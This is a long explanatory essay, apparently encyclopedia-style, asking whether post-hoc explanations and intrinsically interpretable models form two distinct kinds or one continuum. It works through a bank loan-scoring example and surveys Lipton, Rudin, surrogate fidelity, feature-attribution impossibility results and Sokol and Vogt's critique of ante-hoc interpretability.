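# Post-hoc explanations and intrinsically interpretable models: two kinds or one continuum?

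## What are post-hoc explanations and intrinsically interpretable models?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model that a separate procedure produces after training. An intrinsically interpretable model, also called ante-hoc interpretable, is designed so that people can read its structure as the explanation. Both belong to explainable artificial intelligence, a field that tries to make learned models understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. Textbooks and surveys usually present the two as mutually exclusive kinds, while some researchers regard them as points on one scale.

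### Trained models and black boxes

Most machine learning in practical use is supervised learning. A bank, say, holds records of past borrowers. Each record pairs a list of features $x$ (income, debts, late payments) with an outcome $y$ (how well the borrower repaid). A learning algorithm searches a family of functions $H$ for the one whose outputs come closest to the recorded outcomes. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, write the search as

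$$h^* = \arg\min_{h \in H} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(h(x_i), y_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of records and $S$ measures error, for instance as a squared difference. The result $h^*$ is the trained model, a fixed function that turns a new applicant's features into a prediction. What it captures is correlation. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, imagines an image classifier trained on pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. The classifier may end up labelling every orange object a basketball, and it will still score well on test pictures that share the quirk.

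For some families of functions, $h^*$ is short enough to write on an index card, but a neural network is too large for that. It passes the input through many layers, each of which multiplies by learned weights and then applies a nonlinear transformation. One prediction can take millions of multiplications, which nobody can follow by hand, as Molnar (2025) points out in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*. A black box is a model that is too complicated for the person who wants to understand it, or one whose workings the owner keeps hidden. Either condition can hold without the other. A secret model may be trivially simple, and the bank's engineers can print every weight of their own network and still not understand it.

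### Reading a prediction off a model

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results: $y = a_0 + k_1x_1 + \dots + k_nx_n$. Suppose a bank's score starts at 50, gains 0.4 points for every thousand of yearly income, and loses 8 points for every late payment and 0.3 for every percentage point of the debt ratio. An applicant with an income of 40 thousand, two late payments and a debt ratio of 30 percent gets 50 + 16 − 16 − 9 = 41. If the bank requires at least 45, it rejects the application, and anyone can see that one fewer late payment would have raised the score to 49. The credit-scoring company FICO uses a similar method. It trains its models by logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, and Lipton notes that FICO cites interpretability as a reason.

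These weights can be misread. A weight describes a feature's contribution with all the others held fixed, and Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that when features are correlated, the weights no longer give adequate information about what each one contributes. A weight can even change sign. In an example of Lipton's, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age or infancy.

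A decision tree sorts cases by a sequence of tests. At the root, the bank's tree might test whether an applicant has more than one late payment. Applicants who do go to a second test, on whether their debt ratio exceeds 25 percent, and those whose ratio is higher reach a leaf marked "refuse". Our applicant follows this path, so the explanation fits in one sentence: the applicant has more than one late payment and a debt ratio above 25 percent. Algorithms usually grow trees greedily from the top and never revisit a split.

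An additive model keeps the sum of the linear model but replaces each weight with a curve: $F(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$. The training data determine the shape of each curve, and a person reads the model by looking at the plots. Suppose the curve for late payments is 0 for none, −3 for one and −20 for two. If an applicant has two late payments, and their income contributes +12 and their debt ratio −4, the score is 38 from a baseline of 50. The linear model subtracted 8 points for every late payment, whereas the additive model subtracts 3 for the first and 17 more for the second. Single-feature curves cannot express an interaction, such as late payments counting for more when debts are high. The model needs a term in two features for that, which a reader can still inspect as a surface or a heat map.

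### Explaining a loan model after training

Now suppose that the bank uses a neural network and a refused applicant asks why. One way to answer is to fit a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes the procedure in three steps, with car-insurance pricing as the example. Transferred to loans, the bank trains the network, runs it on a set of applicants and records its predictions, and then trains an interpretable model to reproduce those predictions. In the notation of Burkart and Huber, with $b$ for the black box, $I$ for a set of interpretable models (trees of depth three, for instance) and $X$ for the chosen applicants, the surrogate is

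$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \in I} \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} S(w(x), b(x)).$$

This is nearly the formula for ordinary training. If the bank had trained a small tree directly on its repayment records, it would have searched the same set $I$ and minimised the same kind of error. The only difference is that the target would have been the recorded outcomes $y$ instead of the network's outputs $b(x)$.

Because of that target, the error term now measures fidelity, the agreement between the surrogate and the model it explains. If the tree's decisions match the network's for 940 of 1,000 applicants, fidelity is 94 percent, and for the other 60 the tree explains a decision the network did not make. Fidelity is separate from accuracy, since a surrogate can perfectly copy an inaccurate model. It also does not guarantee mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the steps of the explanation to match the model's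 internal steps. A tree could agree with the network on every applicant even if the network computes nothing resembling the tree's tests.

A surrogate fitted to all kinds of applicants is a global explanation. The bank can also fit a surrogate only to cases close to the refused applicant, as the widely used method LIME does. This gives a local explanation, which is valid near that applicant and perhaps nowhere else. Many post-hoc methods do not use a surrogate. An analyst can shuffle one feature's values across the records and measure how much the network's error grows, compute a saliency map that marks the pixels to which an image classifier is most sensitive, or retrieve the past cases that the model treats as most similar to the current one.

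### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Much of the later literature takes its vocabulary from Lipton, who divides proposals for interpretability into transparency ("how does the model work?") and post-hoc explanation ("what else can the model tell me?").

Transparency can hold at the level of the whole model, its parts, or its learning procedure. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation behind a prediction. This can refer to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one prediction, which can differ greatly. A balanced decision tree with 4,096 leaves is too large for a person to survey, but each prediction requires only twelve tests. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, which rules out models that use anonymous or heavily engineered features,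 however short the formula. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but they have no comparable guarantee for modern deep networks.

Post-hoc explanations may be useful even if they don't reveal how a model works. Similarly, a doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis although nobody can inspect the process in the doctor's brain, and the process that produced the diagnosis may be distinct from the one that produced the reasons. But people also give plausible reasons that were never the real ones, and post-hoc explanations may mislead in the same way.

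Lipton did not assign these properties by model family. Human capacity is limited, so a large enough model of any type takes longer than a "reasonable time" to work through, however that time is defined. Lipton therefore writes that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable", and adds that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules. To match a deep network's performance, a linear model often needs hand-engineered features, which make it less decomposable.

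### How the distinction became two boxes

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta et al., 2019) keeps the three levels of transparency but nests them, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Its table of eleven model families marks post-hoc analysis as "Not needed" for linear and logistic regression, decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods, rule learners, additive models and Bayesian models, and as "Needed" for tree ensembles, support vector machines and three types of neural network.

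The survey's discussion of trees is hard to reconcile with that column. A small tree is simulatable, a larger one is only decomposable, and a still larger one with complex feature relations is only algorithmically transparent. The table marks all three "Not needed" because it classifies models by family and ignores their size. The survey also acknowledges that even linear regression may need post-hoc visualisation when the audience is not expert.

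Burkart and Huber draw the most explicit line between the two kinds. They define ante-hoc interpretability as built in from the start of model creation and post-hoc interpretability as created afterwards, and they conclude that learning an interpretable model and fitting a surrogate are "mutually exclusive", because the first gives ante-hoc explainability and the second gives post-hoc explainability. This conclusion is correct under their definitions, but it separates models only by when they were fitted and to what target. Two decision trees of depth three, one trained on repayment records and the other on a network's outputs, fall into opposite categories even if they have the same test at every node.

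The split is nonetheless standard. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, examined eleven papers with taxonomies from 2019 to 2021 and found that the ante-hoc/post-hoc division was one of the few distinctions they shared. Speith objects that such schemes often present their categories as exclusive when methods can fit several at once, and notes that supposedly ante-hoc models with many rules or parameters can become black boxes that need post-hoc methods. Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026) still call their subject a "contrasting paradigm" to post-hoc explanation in the subtitle of *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*. Molnar presents the usual categories but closes the chapter by calling the lines between them blurry.

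### Timing, source and complexity

The distinction is blurry partly because writers use the same two labels but apply different tests. Many classify methods by when the explanation is produced. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, sorts methods by the "stage" at which they generate explanations. *Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI* (2023) informally describes the difference as whether explanations are learned together with the model's parameters or extracted from a model that is already trained.

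Others draw the distinction by whether the explanation consists of the parts that produce the prediction or of something outside them. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) counts a method as intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the critical computation path, so that changing them directly changes the output. A surrogate tree fails this test because the bank can rewrite it without changing which applicants the network rejects.

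In an earlier edition of Molnar's textbook, *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* describes intrinsic interpretability as the result of restricting a model's complexity, but defines the post-hoc alternative by timing. Mixing criteria in this way is common. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) uses a single axis, called "stage", to separate explanations that are part of the model's own computation from those that a separate procedure supplies, but a figure caption describes the axis in terms of when the explanation appears.

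The tests give different verdicts often enough that it pays to keep them apart, as a few explanations from the bank show.

| Explanation | When is it made? | What is it drawn from? | How complex is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-three tree that makes the loan decisions | During training | The model itself | Low |
| Tree with 4,096 leaves that makes the loan decisions | During training | The model itself | High |
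| One applicant's path through that large tree | After training | The model itself | Low |
| Depth-three surrogate for the network | After training | A second model | Low |
| Surrogate with 4,096 leaves for the network | After training | A second model | High |

The row for the applicant's path shows that an explanation can be post-hoc by timing but fully intrinsic by source. Lipton describes an example of the opposite combination, a recommender system by McAuley and Leskovec in which one model predicts ratings while a linked topic model learns from the text of product reviews. The two models train together, and the user sees a list of top words from the topic model as the explanation. Only the reading of the words happens after training, but the words come from a companion to the rating model.

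Timing and source could well be differences in kind. A procedure runs either before or after training ends, and what a person reads either computes the prediction or does not, although hybrid designs that let some information bypass their readable parts make the second distinction less clear. Complexity is a matter of degree. There are trees of every size between one with eight leaves and one with 4,096, and no single number of leaves marks the point where a tree becomes unreadable for everyone. Someone who sees two kinds and someone who sees one continuum may therefore both be right, but about different columns of the table. They disagree only when one of them holds that a particular column decides what an explanation is worth, and researchers who insist on a difference in kind mostly choose source as that column.

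## Why do some researchers hold that the difference is one of kind?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a "chasm" between explaining a black box and using a model that people can read. The paper places readable models on a spectrum, from fully transparent models to ones with a single light constraint, such as requiring the output to rise whenever a certain feature rises. But Rudin claims that a separate explanation of a black box does not belong on that spectrum.

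### Rudin's argument

By "explanation" Rudin means a surrogate. The argument against relying on one runs as follows.

1. Suppose that an explanation were completely faithful to what the original model computes.
2. The explanation would then equal the original model.
3. Nobody would need the original any more, since people could use the explanation alone. The original would have been an interpretable model.
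4. So if a black box really does need a separate explanation, that explanation is not completely faithful and is wrong for some inputs.
5. People who receive an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones, so they have no good reason to trust either the explanation or the black box.

Rudin illustrates the last step with an explanation that agrees with its model 90 percent of the time, and is therefore wrong 10 percent of the time. This overstates the uncertainty about outputs, because a bank that has both a network and a surrogate tree can run them on every applicant and withhold the tree's explanation wherever their outputs differ. But when both refuse an applicant, the comparison doesn't show whether they did so for the same reasons.

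Rudin's main example illustrates that second problem. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and alleged that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, and age and criminal history correlate with race. A linear model with a race term could therefore approximate the scores quite well even if COMPAS never uses race. Rudin would rather call such models "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

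In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by several dozen researchers, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) turn the argument into a definition. According to their glossary, if the mechanisms, values and variables of the second model are clearly the same as those of the original, or scientifically relevant to them, the original "is no longer a black-box" and needs no explaining. Under this definition, explainable AI includes only second models that are unfaithful or whose faithfulness is unknown.

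Nobody can refute this version, but it gives no information about how good surrogates are, because it excludes any surrogate that turns out to be faithful. The glossary also makes opacity depend on the observer, and it allows a black box to be non-interpretable only "temporarily". A network can therefore change from one kind of model into the other without any change to its weights, as soon as somebody works out what it computes.

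### When a surrogate is exact

Suppose that a neural network computes nothing more than the bank's linear score, $s$. It can do so with two hidden units, each of which passes on positive values and replaces negative values with zero:

$$\max(0, s) - \max(0, -s) = s.$$

We can now add ten thousand more pairs of units. The two units in a pair receive the same randomly chosen input weights, and the output layer adds one and subtracts the other, so each pair cancels out. The network still returns $s$ for every possible applicant, but an engineer who prints its weights will find 20,002 units and no obvious pattern. If the bank fits a linear surrogate to the network's outputs for a few sufficiently varied applicants, it recovers all four coefficients exactly.

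This surrogate is a post-hoc explanation because a separate procedure produced it after training. It is also an interpretable model, the same formula the bank could have used from the start. It has perfect fidelity but poor mechanistic faithfulness, as nothing in the formula corresponds to the cancelling pairs.

Rudin is right that the bank no longer needs the network in this case. But the surrogate equals the network only as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and it is still a post-hoc explanation, even though it is a perfect one. It is less clear what Afroogh and colleagues would conclude. The surrogate and the network have different mechanisms, which suggests that the surrogate is not completely faithful and that the network remains a black box. But the surrogate correctly shows every applicant how the score responds to each feature.

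The example is contrived, and large networks rarely compute anything so simple. If a function has no short description, every short surrogate for it must be wrong somewhere, a limit that information theory makes precise. It is also hard to know that a surrogate is exact. A surrogate could match the network on every past applicant and still miss a hidden unit that becomes active only above an income of 500 thousand, if no past applicant earned that much. The claim that "explanations must be wrong" therefore holds only for short explanations of complicated functions. The length of the explanation, the complexity of the function and how often the explanation is wrong are all matters of degree.

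The argument also doesn't cover explanations that are incomplete without being wrong. One of Rudin's examples is a counterfactual explanation, which tells an applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed $1,000 less. The bank can check this by running the network once on the altered application. If the altered application passes, the explanation is entirely true of the network, even though it couldn't replace the network. Rudin instead objects that several changes might reverse the decision, and the bank doesn't know which would be easiest for the applicant.

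Saliency maps raise a similar problem. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Such a map may correctly show which part of the image the network uses, but not how the network uses it. The map fails because it contains too little information, and the amount of information in an explanation is a matter of degree.

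Afroogh and colleagues describe the resulting tension as a paradox in which deep explanations are faithful to the model but too complicated for users, while superficial ones are easy to follow but unfaithful. This seems a fair description of the two extremes, but it does not show that nothing useful lies between them. The linear surrogate above, for example, is both easy to follow and correct about every output.

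### What remains of the practical advice

Rudin advises using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and suggests two possible rules. The stricter would bar organisations from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The milder would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

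Both rules depend on whether accurate interpretable models exist, not on the claim that explanations must be wrong. Rudin has good evidence that such models often do exist for tables of meaningful features. The CORELS algorithm found a list of three rules, using only age, sex and number of past offences, that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. In a 2018 competition on credit data, FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but an interpretable additive model performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and repairing the data brought significant gains.

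Rudin also gives a reason to expect more such cases. Finite data usually allow many models that are about equally accurate, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. Rudin presents this as a theory to be tested. She also grants that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, and that finding the simple model can take a lot of computation and expertise.

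The advice also has an odd relationship to surrogates. Wherever a surrogate agrees with the network, the two are right or wrong together, so their accuracies can differ by at most the share of cases on which they disagree:

$$|\text{accuracy of surrogate} - \text{accuracy of network}| \le 1 - \text{fidelity}.$$

If the network is right about 900 of 1,000 applicants and the tree agrees with it on 940, the tree is right about at least 840 and at most 960. A surrogate with 99 percent fidelity is an interpretable model whose accuracy is within one percentage point of the network's, so the bank could deploy it instead. The case for keeping the black box therefore weakens as the explanation improves. This supports Rudin's advice, but it treats a surrogate as a model the bank could deploy like any other interpretable model, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp divide between post-hoc explanations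 and interpretable models.

### What feature attributions cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study post-hoc methods that assign each feature a number for its contribution to a single prediction, without replacing the model. The best known are SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path between two inputs. Both compare the prediction with a baseline, such as the average prediction for past applicants, and both satisfy two axioms.

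The first axiom is completeness. The attributions $\Phi_j$ must add up to the difference between the prediction for the applicant $x$ and the average prediction over the baseline distribution $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f, \mu, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)].$$

The second is linearity. If the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature must receive the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

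The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the question is about. Second, the family of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this second assumption.

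An attribution can fail to show how a small change in an input would affect a model's score. For a model that uses only income, the axioms require the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score over the baseline. Suppose that an applicant earns 40 thousand and that two such models both give a score of 0 at that income. Between 35 and 45 thousand, model A adds a point for every extra thousand, while model B subtracts one. The baseline is a set of past applicants, half of whom have incomes spread evenly over this range, so both models average 0 for them. Suppose also that both models average −20 for the other half, whose incomes fall outside the range. The overall average is then −10 for each model, so income gets an attribution of +10 in both cases, even though a small raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt under model B.

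Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general result as a statement about hypothesis tests. A user looks at the attribution and decides which of two behaviours the model has near $x$. Specificity is the chance of correctly recognising the first behaviour and sensitivity the chance of correctly recognising the second, each taken for the least favourable model in the family. For every complete and linear method, and for every way of reading its numbers,

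$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss that ignores the model achieves equality, so the user has no guarantee of doing better than guessing. The result covers two common uses of attributions: finding out whether an applicant should raise or lower the value of a feature, and checking whether a model responds to a feature it should ignore.

Worst cases may be rare among networks that people train in practice, so the paper also looks at average cases. For a simple family of one-variable polynomials with a random coefficient, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25 and 50 percent of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME sometimes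 did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on the images.

The theorem does not rule out every post-hoc method. Attributions are reliable for linear models, and the gradient shows how the output responds to extremely small changes. For larger changes, the user can query the model many times, which is also a post-hoc method. With ten features and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect, without false alarms, more than 90 percent of cases in which a 5 percent change in the features moves the output by more than 1 percent.

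Models A and B each use a single feature, and anyone could read them from a plot, yet an analyst who computed SHAP values for them would still be misled. Reducing a whole curve to one number loses information whether or not the model is readable, so this loss does not distinguish black boxes from interpretable models.

Related results support the same conclusion. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that when features are correlated, attributions to single features can fail even for extremely simple functions, but attributions to groups of features can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The four-line proof, which has been checked by computer, assumes only that equally good models can rely on different features. This is close to what Rudin hopes for when looking for a readable model in the Rashomon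 set. Suppose that one model relies more on income and an equally good one relies more on savings. If a bank switches from one to the other, the ranking must change to remain faithful but stay the same to be stable. The result applies to linear models as much as to networks.

### Unreliability in practice

Swamy, Frej and Käser make a more practical case in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* (2023; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025). They want explanations to arrive within seconds, be accurate or at least come with a level of confidence, suggest an action, make sense to people outside computer science, and stay consistent across similar cases. Post-hoc methods often take tens of minutes, usually give no measure of confidence, and can produce different explanations when the random seed changes.

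These researchers' most worrying evidence is that post-hoc explanation methods contradict one another. Studies covering more than 50 methods, on data from criminal justice, healthcare and education, found strong and systematic disagreement about the same predictions. When experts were asked to choose the best explanation, no method emerged as the most trusted, and people mostly preferred explanations that matched what they already believed. If the methods all measure the same thing, they can't all be right. But they may measure different things, since a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the input, while SHAP describes a comparison with a baseline.

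Swamy and colleagues propose neural networks with readable parts, rather than a return to small trees and linear models. Others pursue the same aim with language models trained to be interpretable. In Swamy and colleagues' InterpretCC design, the network first selects a few features or groups of features for each input and passes only those to specialised subnetworks. A user can be certain that the other features played no part in the subnetworks' prediction. But it is still as hard to read how a subnetwork uses the features it receives as it is in an ordinary neural network.

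Their other proposal, I2MD, extracts knowledge graphs from a language model at several points during training and compares them to see what the model has learned and when. They present I2MD as intrinsic design, but a separate procedure extracts the graphs, and the graphs do not compute the model's outputs. I2MD is therefore much closer, by the test of source, to the post-hoc methods they want to move away from.

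### Are post-hoc explanations rationalisations?

Critics also object that post-hoc explanations are rationalisations, plausible stories that had no part in producing the decision. A surrogate works differently from the network and sometimes gives different answers, so critics conclude that it offers only an illusion of understanding, or too little understanding to be useful. Afroogh and colleagues illustrate the danger with a study of 457 clinicians, whose diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they worked with a biased model and its explanations. The explanations did not help them notice the bias.

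One reply from the philosophy of science is that both facts about surrogates are true but the conclusion does not follow, because scientists often learn from false models. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract each other. No such molecules exist, but a student who learns the law understands why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. LIME's linear models are false in a comparable way. They are simple enough to grasp, they set features to zero if these make little difference nearby, and they cover mainly small changes of the sort an applicant could make.

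This is a good answer to the claim that an unfaithful model can never provide understanding, but it helps less in deciding whether to believe a particular surrogate. Physicists know from measurement roughly when the ideal gas law breaks down. Someone would have to test each surrogate in the same way, and the disagreement between explanation methods suggests that this often doesn't happen.

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez also defends simple surrogates but doubts that they are idealisations in either of the usual senses. Scientists make some idealisations temporarily, because they can't yet solve the full problem, and put the details back later. Páez observes that a surrogate with all the details put back would "become the very object it is meant to explain". Other idealisations keep only the causes that make a difference. But many different surrogates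 can fit equally well, so a good fit doesn't show that a surrogate has picked out the true causes.

Páez therefore judges a surrogate by what people can do with it. It must approximate the original reasonably well, and user studies must show that its intended audience understands it. For example, Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree from a random forest (a large collection of trees that vote) for predicting diabetes risk. Participants used the tree to work out what would change a prediction and to find groups of patients at high risk, and they answered more questions about these groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. The defence does not extend to local post-hoc methods, which Páez considers fragile and helpful only to people who already have some grasp of the whole model.

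The other two examples are a set of decision lists for predicting strokes and a checklist for bail decisions. The checklist uses only age and previous failures to appear in court, and matches random forests with 64 features. Páez treats both examples as surrogates, but as Páez describes them, their designers fitted them directly to data, which makes them intrinsically interpretable models by the usual definition. If usefulness to the reader is what counts, this hardly matters, and Rudin's distinction loses much of its importance. A critic would reply that usefulness isn't enough, because a surrogate that relied on race could help people predict COMPAS scores and still give them a false belief about how COMPAS works.

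Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts that it is often computationally infeasible to find explanations that are both readable and faithful, but argues that science can manage without them. Oh proposes a standard called "bounded factivity", which allows an explanation to simplify provided that its users state where it holds and test what follows from it. The main example is a study by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes from images of pancreatic tissue and used post-hoc methods to see which parts of the images mattered. The results suggested that fat cells lie closer to the hormone-producing islets in people with the disease. The researchers then measured the distances and confirmed the association statistically, allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

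In that study, the finding about fat cells depends on the measurements and would stand even if the explanation had completely misdescribed the network, because the explanation only had to suggest where to look. This is a real use for post-hoc methods, but it does not show that they describe networks correctly. Oh also admits that the paper gives no way to measure whether the bounds on an explanation are tight enough.

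Oh argues against Rudin that both kinds of explanation are simplifications. An interpretable model simplifies the world, a surrogate simplifies another model, and it seems arbitrary to accept the first and reject the second. This comparison is reasonable for a scientist who wants to learn about diabetes, but it works less well for a bank. A small decision tree that makes the loan decisions may predict repayment badly, but its tests correctly explain each refusal because they produced it. A surrogate can be wrong about both repayment and the reason for a refusal. Klein and colleagues could check their explanation against tissue, whereas a refused applicant wants to know what the network did, which can only be checked against the network itself, for instance by running it again on altered applications.

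## Do intrinsically interpretable models explain themselves?

The tree with 4,096 leaves produces the bank's refusals in the same way as a small tree, but an applicant will learn very little from a printout of it. Many researchers nevertheless assume that a model with a transparent mechanism explains its outputs by default. This is one of three positions that *GFGE* (2026) finds in the literature. Sokol and Vogt (2023) reject this assumption in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*. They argue that a person or an algorithm still has to work out an explanation from a transparent model, so the boundary between ante-hoc and post-hoc methods is vague.

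### From transparency to understanding

Their argument builds on *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* by Sokol and Flach (2021), which defines explainability as

$$\text{Explainability} = \text{Reasoning}(\text{Transparency} \mid \text{Background Knowledge}).$$

The bar means "given", as in probability. Transparency is the information a person has about how the model works. Reasoning turns this information into an answer, and its success depends on what the person already knows. For example, anyone can watch an object fall off a table, but how well they understand what happened depends on how much physics they know. Sokol and Vogt replace "Background Knowledge" with "Context", which also covers the situation in which people use the model.

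Nobody can put numbers into this formula, but it is useful because it treats reading a model as a separate step. That step always comes after training, and a person or a program can do it. If a loan officer traces an applicant's path through the tree, most writers would call the result an intrinsic explanation. A program that prints the same path gives the same information, so it would be odd to call its output post-hoc.

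The formula also makes interpretability a matter of degree. Rudin counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand. Sokol and Flach reply that people understand models to different extents, so this definition describes a continuous range. Sokol and Vogt call it a "spectrum of opaqueness". The spectrum orders combinations of a model, an audience and a purpose rather than models alone, since a table of regression weights may be clear to an actuary and opaque to an applicant.

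Some of the vagueness comes from the word "ante-hoc". Rudin calls a model interpretable if its form obeys constraints from its field of application, while other writers call it interpretable if people can follow how it works. A model can meet either condition without the other. If the bank constrains its network so that an extra late payment never raises the score, experts can rely on that one property, but they still can't follow how the network works. Sokol and Vogt agree with Rudin that domain constraints suit high-stakes decisions best, but they object that models built this way may help only the engineers and experts who already know how to read them.

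### Transparent models that people cannot read

Sokol and Vogt's main example is the large tree, because a program can extract from it the short rule that applies to a particular applicant or group of applicants. They point out that Rudin also briefly acknowledges that a transparent model may grow overwhelmingly large while its explanations stay small.

Even one path through a tree can contain more than an applicant needs to know. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who has more than one late payment and a debt ratio above 25 percent, and also anyone who has no steady job and asks for more than a year's income. The tree tests late payments first. An applicant with two late payments, a debt ratio of 20 percent, no steady job and a request for more than a year's income goes through four tests before the refusal. The last two conditions alone would have been enough. Rearranging the tree doesn't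 help, because the feature at the root appears on every path, including paths to refusals that don't depend on it.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, study this problem in general. Write $\kappa(x)$ for the decision on applicant $x$. A set of features $S$ is sufficient for the decision $c$ on applicant $v$ if every possible applicant with the same values for those features gets the same decision:

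$$\text{if } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S, \text{ then } \kappa(x) = c.$$

A set of features sufficient for a decision is irreducible if removing any feature makes it insufficient. Izza and colleagues prove that a path in a decision tree can be arbitrarily longer than such a set, even in the smallest tree for a given function. If a bank refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs and checks the signs in turn, an applicant with only the tenth sign will go through ten tests, although that sign alone is enough for a refusal.

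In *No silver bullet* (2023), Marques-Silva and Ignatiev examined a published decision tree for diagnosing heart disease and found a path with 19 tests, at least ten of them unnecessary. They also trained trees of depth six and eight on public datasets. For the worst datasets, a program could remove about 60 percent of the conditions from an average path. They concluded that even interpretable models must be explained, since people can rarely find a reason with no unnecessary conditions by looking at the tree.

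This conclusion depends on what people want from an explanation. The 19-test path is redundant but true, and an auditor who wants to follow the computation needs all of it. An irreducible reason is shorter and shows the applicant what was enough for the decision, but it has less mechanistic faithfulness because it leaves out tests that the tree performed.

Another of Sokol and Vogt's examples is a sparse linear model over features that nobody can interpret. Suppose a neural network turns the text of each application into 300 numbers, and the bank's score is 50 plus 4 times the 17th number minus 9 times the 203rd. The calculation is easy, but nobody knows what the 203rd number means. To explain the score, someone would have to relate the numbers to things people recognise, such as mentions of a previous bankruptcy. Extracting a shorter rule would not help, because the formula is already short.

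Even a model with meaningful features may not explain itself, as Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) argue in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*. A person can read every weight in a linear model with 10,000 features and correctly say that the model adds up all the contributions, but for most audiences this explains nothing. Merry and colleagues therefore ask for verified accounts of every part of a model and of how the parts combine, in terms the audience understands. Sorting the 10,000 features into groups such as demographics and medications could make this possible, but only if meaningful groups exist.

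They carry out the whole procedure for PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use. The model has 12 predictors and three interaction terms. Their explanation has 12 accounts of single predictors, four of how groups of predictors combine, and one of the whole model. They drafted it with generative AI and checked it by hand against the original publications. Other researchers had built the model years earlier, so even this explanation of an interpretable model is post-hoc in its timing.

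Merry and colleagues call a model "explainable" if an adequate explanation exists and "explained" once somebody has produced and verified one. This distinction avoids an odd result of the glossary by Afroogh and colleagues, in which a network stops being a black box when somebody works out what it computes. Under Merry and colleagues' definitions, the network was already explainable before somebody explained it.

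They are less convincing about why dense networks fail. A small network with four inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections. They consider it intractable to search the $2^{336}$, or about $10^{101}$, possible subsets of these connections for meaningful parts. But a linear model with 336 features has just as many connections and subsets, and it is easy to divide into parts. Their better argument is that every unit in a dense network connects to every unit in the next layer, so the wiring doesn't show where one part ends and another begins.

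### Explanations that are late but true

Sokol and Vogt also give examples of explanations that are produced after training and are still true of the model. One is the counterfactual, which ideally names the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Many post-hoc methods search for one by querying the model, but a program can also find one in a decision tree's structure, because two leaves with the same parent differ only in the outcome of the last test. Suppose an applicant with a debt ratio of 30 percent reaches a leaf marked "refuse", while the neighbouring leaf, for ratios of up to 25 percent, is marked "approve". The bank can truthfully say that it would have approved the loan at a debt ratio of 25 percent.

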